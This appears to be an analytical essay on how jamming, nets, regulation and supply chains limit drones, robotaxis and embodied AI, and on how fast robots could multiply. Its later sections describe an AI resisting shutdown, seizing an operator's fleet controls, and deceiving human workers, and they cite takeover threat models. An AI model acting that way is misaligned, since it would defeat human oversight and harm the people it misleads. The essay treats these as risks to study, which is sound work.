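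The technology has spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* was still sceptical. In July 2026 *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reported that AI targeting had reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026.

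RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, finds that Russian jamming had not kept pace. It cites analysts' assessment that drones struck Russian supply vehicles 130 times in May 2026. This count shows that many drones got through, but not how many failed.

Jamming still works against machines that need a signal from outside. Watling reports that it can keep radio-controlled drones out of an area, and Kostiuk and colleagues report that it cut the accuracy of satellite-guided Excalibur shells from 70% to 6% in 2023. A robotaxi that relied on satellite positioning or remote staff would have the same weakness.

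### Nets, interceptors and bad weather

A net stops a drone regardless of what its software recognises or its pilot intends. In the Ukrainian town of Izium, a canopy of netting tangles drones' propellers (Michigan Public, 2026). Ukraine's government wants to protect 4,000 kilometres of road with nets by the end of 2026 (Reuters, *Ukraine to cover 4,000 km of roads with anti-drone nets by year-end*, 2026). Crews had netted 1,066 kilometres by about midsummer (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine has netted over 1,000 kilometers of road*, 2026).

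While warehouse owners adapt their floors for robots, Ukraine is fitting its roads with nets to keep drones out. The nets are fairly cheap. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine to equip another 4,000 km of roads with anti-drone protection* (2026) mentions an additional 1.6 billion hryvnias for them. If that paid for all 4,000 kilometres, each would cost 400,000 hryvnias, or somewhat under $10,000, though the full cost may well be higher.

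Connolly, reporting for the German broadcaster DW, found that the nets often deflect or slow small drones but can't stop heavy ones. RSIS adds that drones have flown in through holes and entrances to attack the vehicles underneath. A barrier has to be strong enough to stop the machine and has to cover every way in, which is hard over thousands of kilometres of road.

Defenders also shoot drones down. About 10% of Ukraine's long-range strike drones get through Russian air defences to their targets, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, which cites the British research institute RUSI. For Russian drones, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* gives a hit rate of about 17% in December 2025, or 28% counting only armed drones. Both armies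 keep launching drones even though most don't reach their targets.

Defences can also catch up with a weapon that worked well at first. Militarnyi reports that the hit rate of one type of guided rocket fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to about 8% in many cases in 2025, as Russian air defences adapted. Today's hit rates for AI-guided drones may fall in the same way.

Concealment still gives some protection, though the evidence is mixed. CSIS reports that recognition software can see through decoys and camouflage that fool people, but also that the software has difficulty with camouflaged and fast-moving targets. Watling found that FPV drones do not work in bad weather. Russian soldiers advance in groups of two to five, and larger groups follow when the weather hides them.

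Ground robots face more obstacles than drones and remain experimental, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. But they have the advantage of being slow. A remote driver can cope with a two-second video delay at 15 kilometres an hour, because the robot travels only about eight metres in that time. An FPV drone pilot with the same delay would probably crash.

| Obstacle | Robotaxi with a careful operator | Machine whose operator accepts losses and harm |
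|---|---|---|
| Cone, sign or painted line | Usually stops it or turns it away | Has no force of its own |
| Person standing in the way | Stops it | May not stop it |
| Permit or boundary on a map | Keeps it out | Works only if the operator complies |
| Jamming or a lost data link | May stop it where it is | Stops it if it needs the link |
| Net or wall | Stops it | Stops it if strong enough and without gaps |
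| Empty battery or broken part | Stops it | Stops it, but another may follow |
| Storm or soft ground | Operator may suspend service | Some machines fail, and the operator may accept this |

In war, the most important marker may be a gesture of surrender. A soldier with raised hands is safe only if whoever controls the weapon notices and respects the gesture. Kostiuk and colleagues found that people still make the lethal decisions in Ukraine, and the drone makers told NPR that a human selects each target. But when a drone finishes its flight without a link, the pilot cannot call off the strike if the target surrenders in the last few seconds. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

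### Stopping a whole fleet at once

California's order of November 2026 removed Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Protesters with cones could not have done this, since they have to stop cars one at a time. A regulator can restrict a large fleet almost as easily as a small one, because the operator can change what every car does through its software.

This kind of control works only if the regulator knows who runs the machines, the operator obeys, the machines receive the command and carry it out, and somebody notices the problem in time. California acted six days after cars entered the closed lanes near Burlingame, which was fast for a government agency but would be slow if a fleet were deliberately causing harm.

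Waymo obeys because it wants to keep its permits and customers. An enemy army doesn't need a permit, but its suppliers may have power over it. Kostiuk and colleagues describe how Chinese export restrictions showed that the Russian and Ukrainian armies both depend on Chinese chips, magnets, motors and batteries. They also warn that Ukraine depends heavily on a single satellite provider, which could restrict service in a given area.

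Making a machine harder to jam can also make it harder to recall. If a drone needs no signal for the last part of its flight, the enemy can't jam its signal during that time, but its pilot can't call it off either. The same would be true of a delivery robot or a car that could work for days without contacting its operator. Developers have good reasons to want this independence, as the Wuhan stoppage suggests. They could keep some control by programming the machine to go to a safe place and wait if it loses contact for a set time, but anyone with access to the software could remove that rule.

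An AI pursuing its own goals would have a reason to avoid being shut down, because it could not achieve them once switched off. If it gained control of the operator's systems, it could also send commands to the whole fleet. Central control therefore strongly limits a fleet while the right people hold it, but losing it would be a serious danger.

### Would the physical world slow down a much more capable AI?

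Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world gradually, as earlier technologies did. They forecast transformative effects "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay). Their later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes a long chain of causes between a more capable model and any effect on society. The benefits and risks come when people use AI, so companies and governments have many chances to influence the outcome.

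Robotaxis fit this view well, as Waymo's year of preparation in Denver showed. A perfect driving program would still need cars, staff and permits.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the AI. They add that the limits should lie there, so the claim is partly a recommendation. A law against unapproved robots slows their spread only while a government enforces it, so an AI or a company that could evade the law would weaken the argument.

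Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, expect physical change to be much faster once AI can do most human thinking. They describe three stages in which AI first directs human workers, robots then replace those workers and build more robots, and nanotechnology eventually speeds up production further. By the end, the amount of physical labour could double within days. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, advanced AI systems also direct a rapid build-up of robot factories.

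The first stage matters most for the limits on embodied AI because it needs no new robots. A person following instructions through an earpiece can climb stairs, plug in a charger and open a jar. GPT-6 Astra was good at choosing what to do with objects but poor at handling them, and a human worker could do the handling. A summary on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) puts the possible gain from AI-directed labour at ten times today's physical output within a few years.

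That estimate is speculative, and some of the work would take time however good the instructions were, because concrete has to harden and a new power line needs permission. On the other hand, a commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* at the forum LessWrong relays David Manheim's argument that, if the best workers are many times better than average, the essay may underestimate how much the rest could gain from AI direction.

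Human workers can also refuse. An AI that depended on them would need to pay, persuade or deceive them, and any of these could lead somebody to report it. This protection is limited because most people on a large project see only a small part of it and have little reason to ask who wrote the plan. It would disappear if robots could do the work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* points out that many ways AI could take over depend on its control of new physical infrastructure, so faster robot production could bring that danger sooner.

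### How fast could robots multiply?

If the number of robots doubles every *T* years, growing from *N* to *M* takes

*T* × log₂(*M* / *N*)

years. Amazon has about a million warehouse robots. Going from a million robots to a billion takes about ten doublings, which is ten years if each takes a year and ten weeks if each takes a week. Governments might write new laws in ten years, but could do very little in ten weeks.

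Researchers who expect fast growth have suggested rates across this whole range. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses standard data on US industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling, and the limits natural resources might impose, in a later Forethought conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?* The figures may differ because they describe different stages of technology. Even yearly doubling would be far faster than any large economy has ever grown.

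Some living things multiply quickly, which is one argument that machines could have very short doubling times too. The commenter on LessWrong asks why evolution should have found the fastest possible rate, and suggests that engineers could beat it. Engineers might, but a microbe can build its whole body from simple chemicals around it, while a robot needs refined metals, motors and computer chips. Chip factories are among the hardest factories to copy.

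Ukraine's drone industry shows how quickly people can increase production of a simple machine. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, it produced about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025. That is a 900-fold increase, or a doubling about every four months. LSE IDEAS expects seven million drones in 2026. If the 2025 and 2026 totals count the same kinds of drone, growth has slowed to about one doubling every 19 months.

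Supporters of the fast view can point out that this happened without advanced AI running the factories. But the industry started from almost nothing and drew workers and parts from the rest of the economy, including many parts from China. An entire economy has nowhere else to draw them from, so it would have to build the extra mines, power stations and chip factories itself.

The war in Ukraine also removed many of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow AI down. Ukraine needed weapons urgently, tested them in combat and accepted failures that no robotaxi regulator would allow. This supports their view that rules and institutions cause much of the delay in peacetime. It also suggests that governments racing one another might remove those delays within a year or two, even though a race is when the delays would be most useful.

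Governments can still act quickly on the AI models themselves. Binder notes that the United States temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, because of the model's hacking abilities. Such controls can restrict an AI system before it has any robots to direct, but they work only if the company complies and the model has not already spread.

Researchers could test the fast view by giving some construction or repair crews instructions from an AI and comparing their output with that of similar crews working as usual. If the AI-directed crews finished several times as much, today's clumsy robot hands would be a much weaker limit on what AI can do in the physical world. A gain of 10 or 20% would suggest that materials, permits and the work itself still limit how fast crews can finish.
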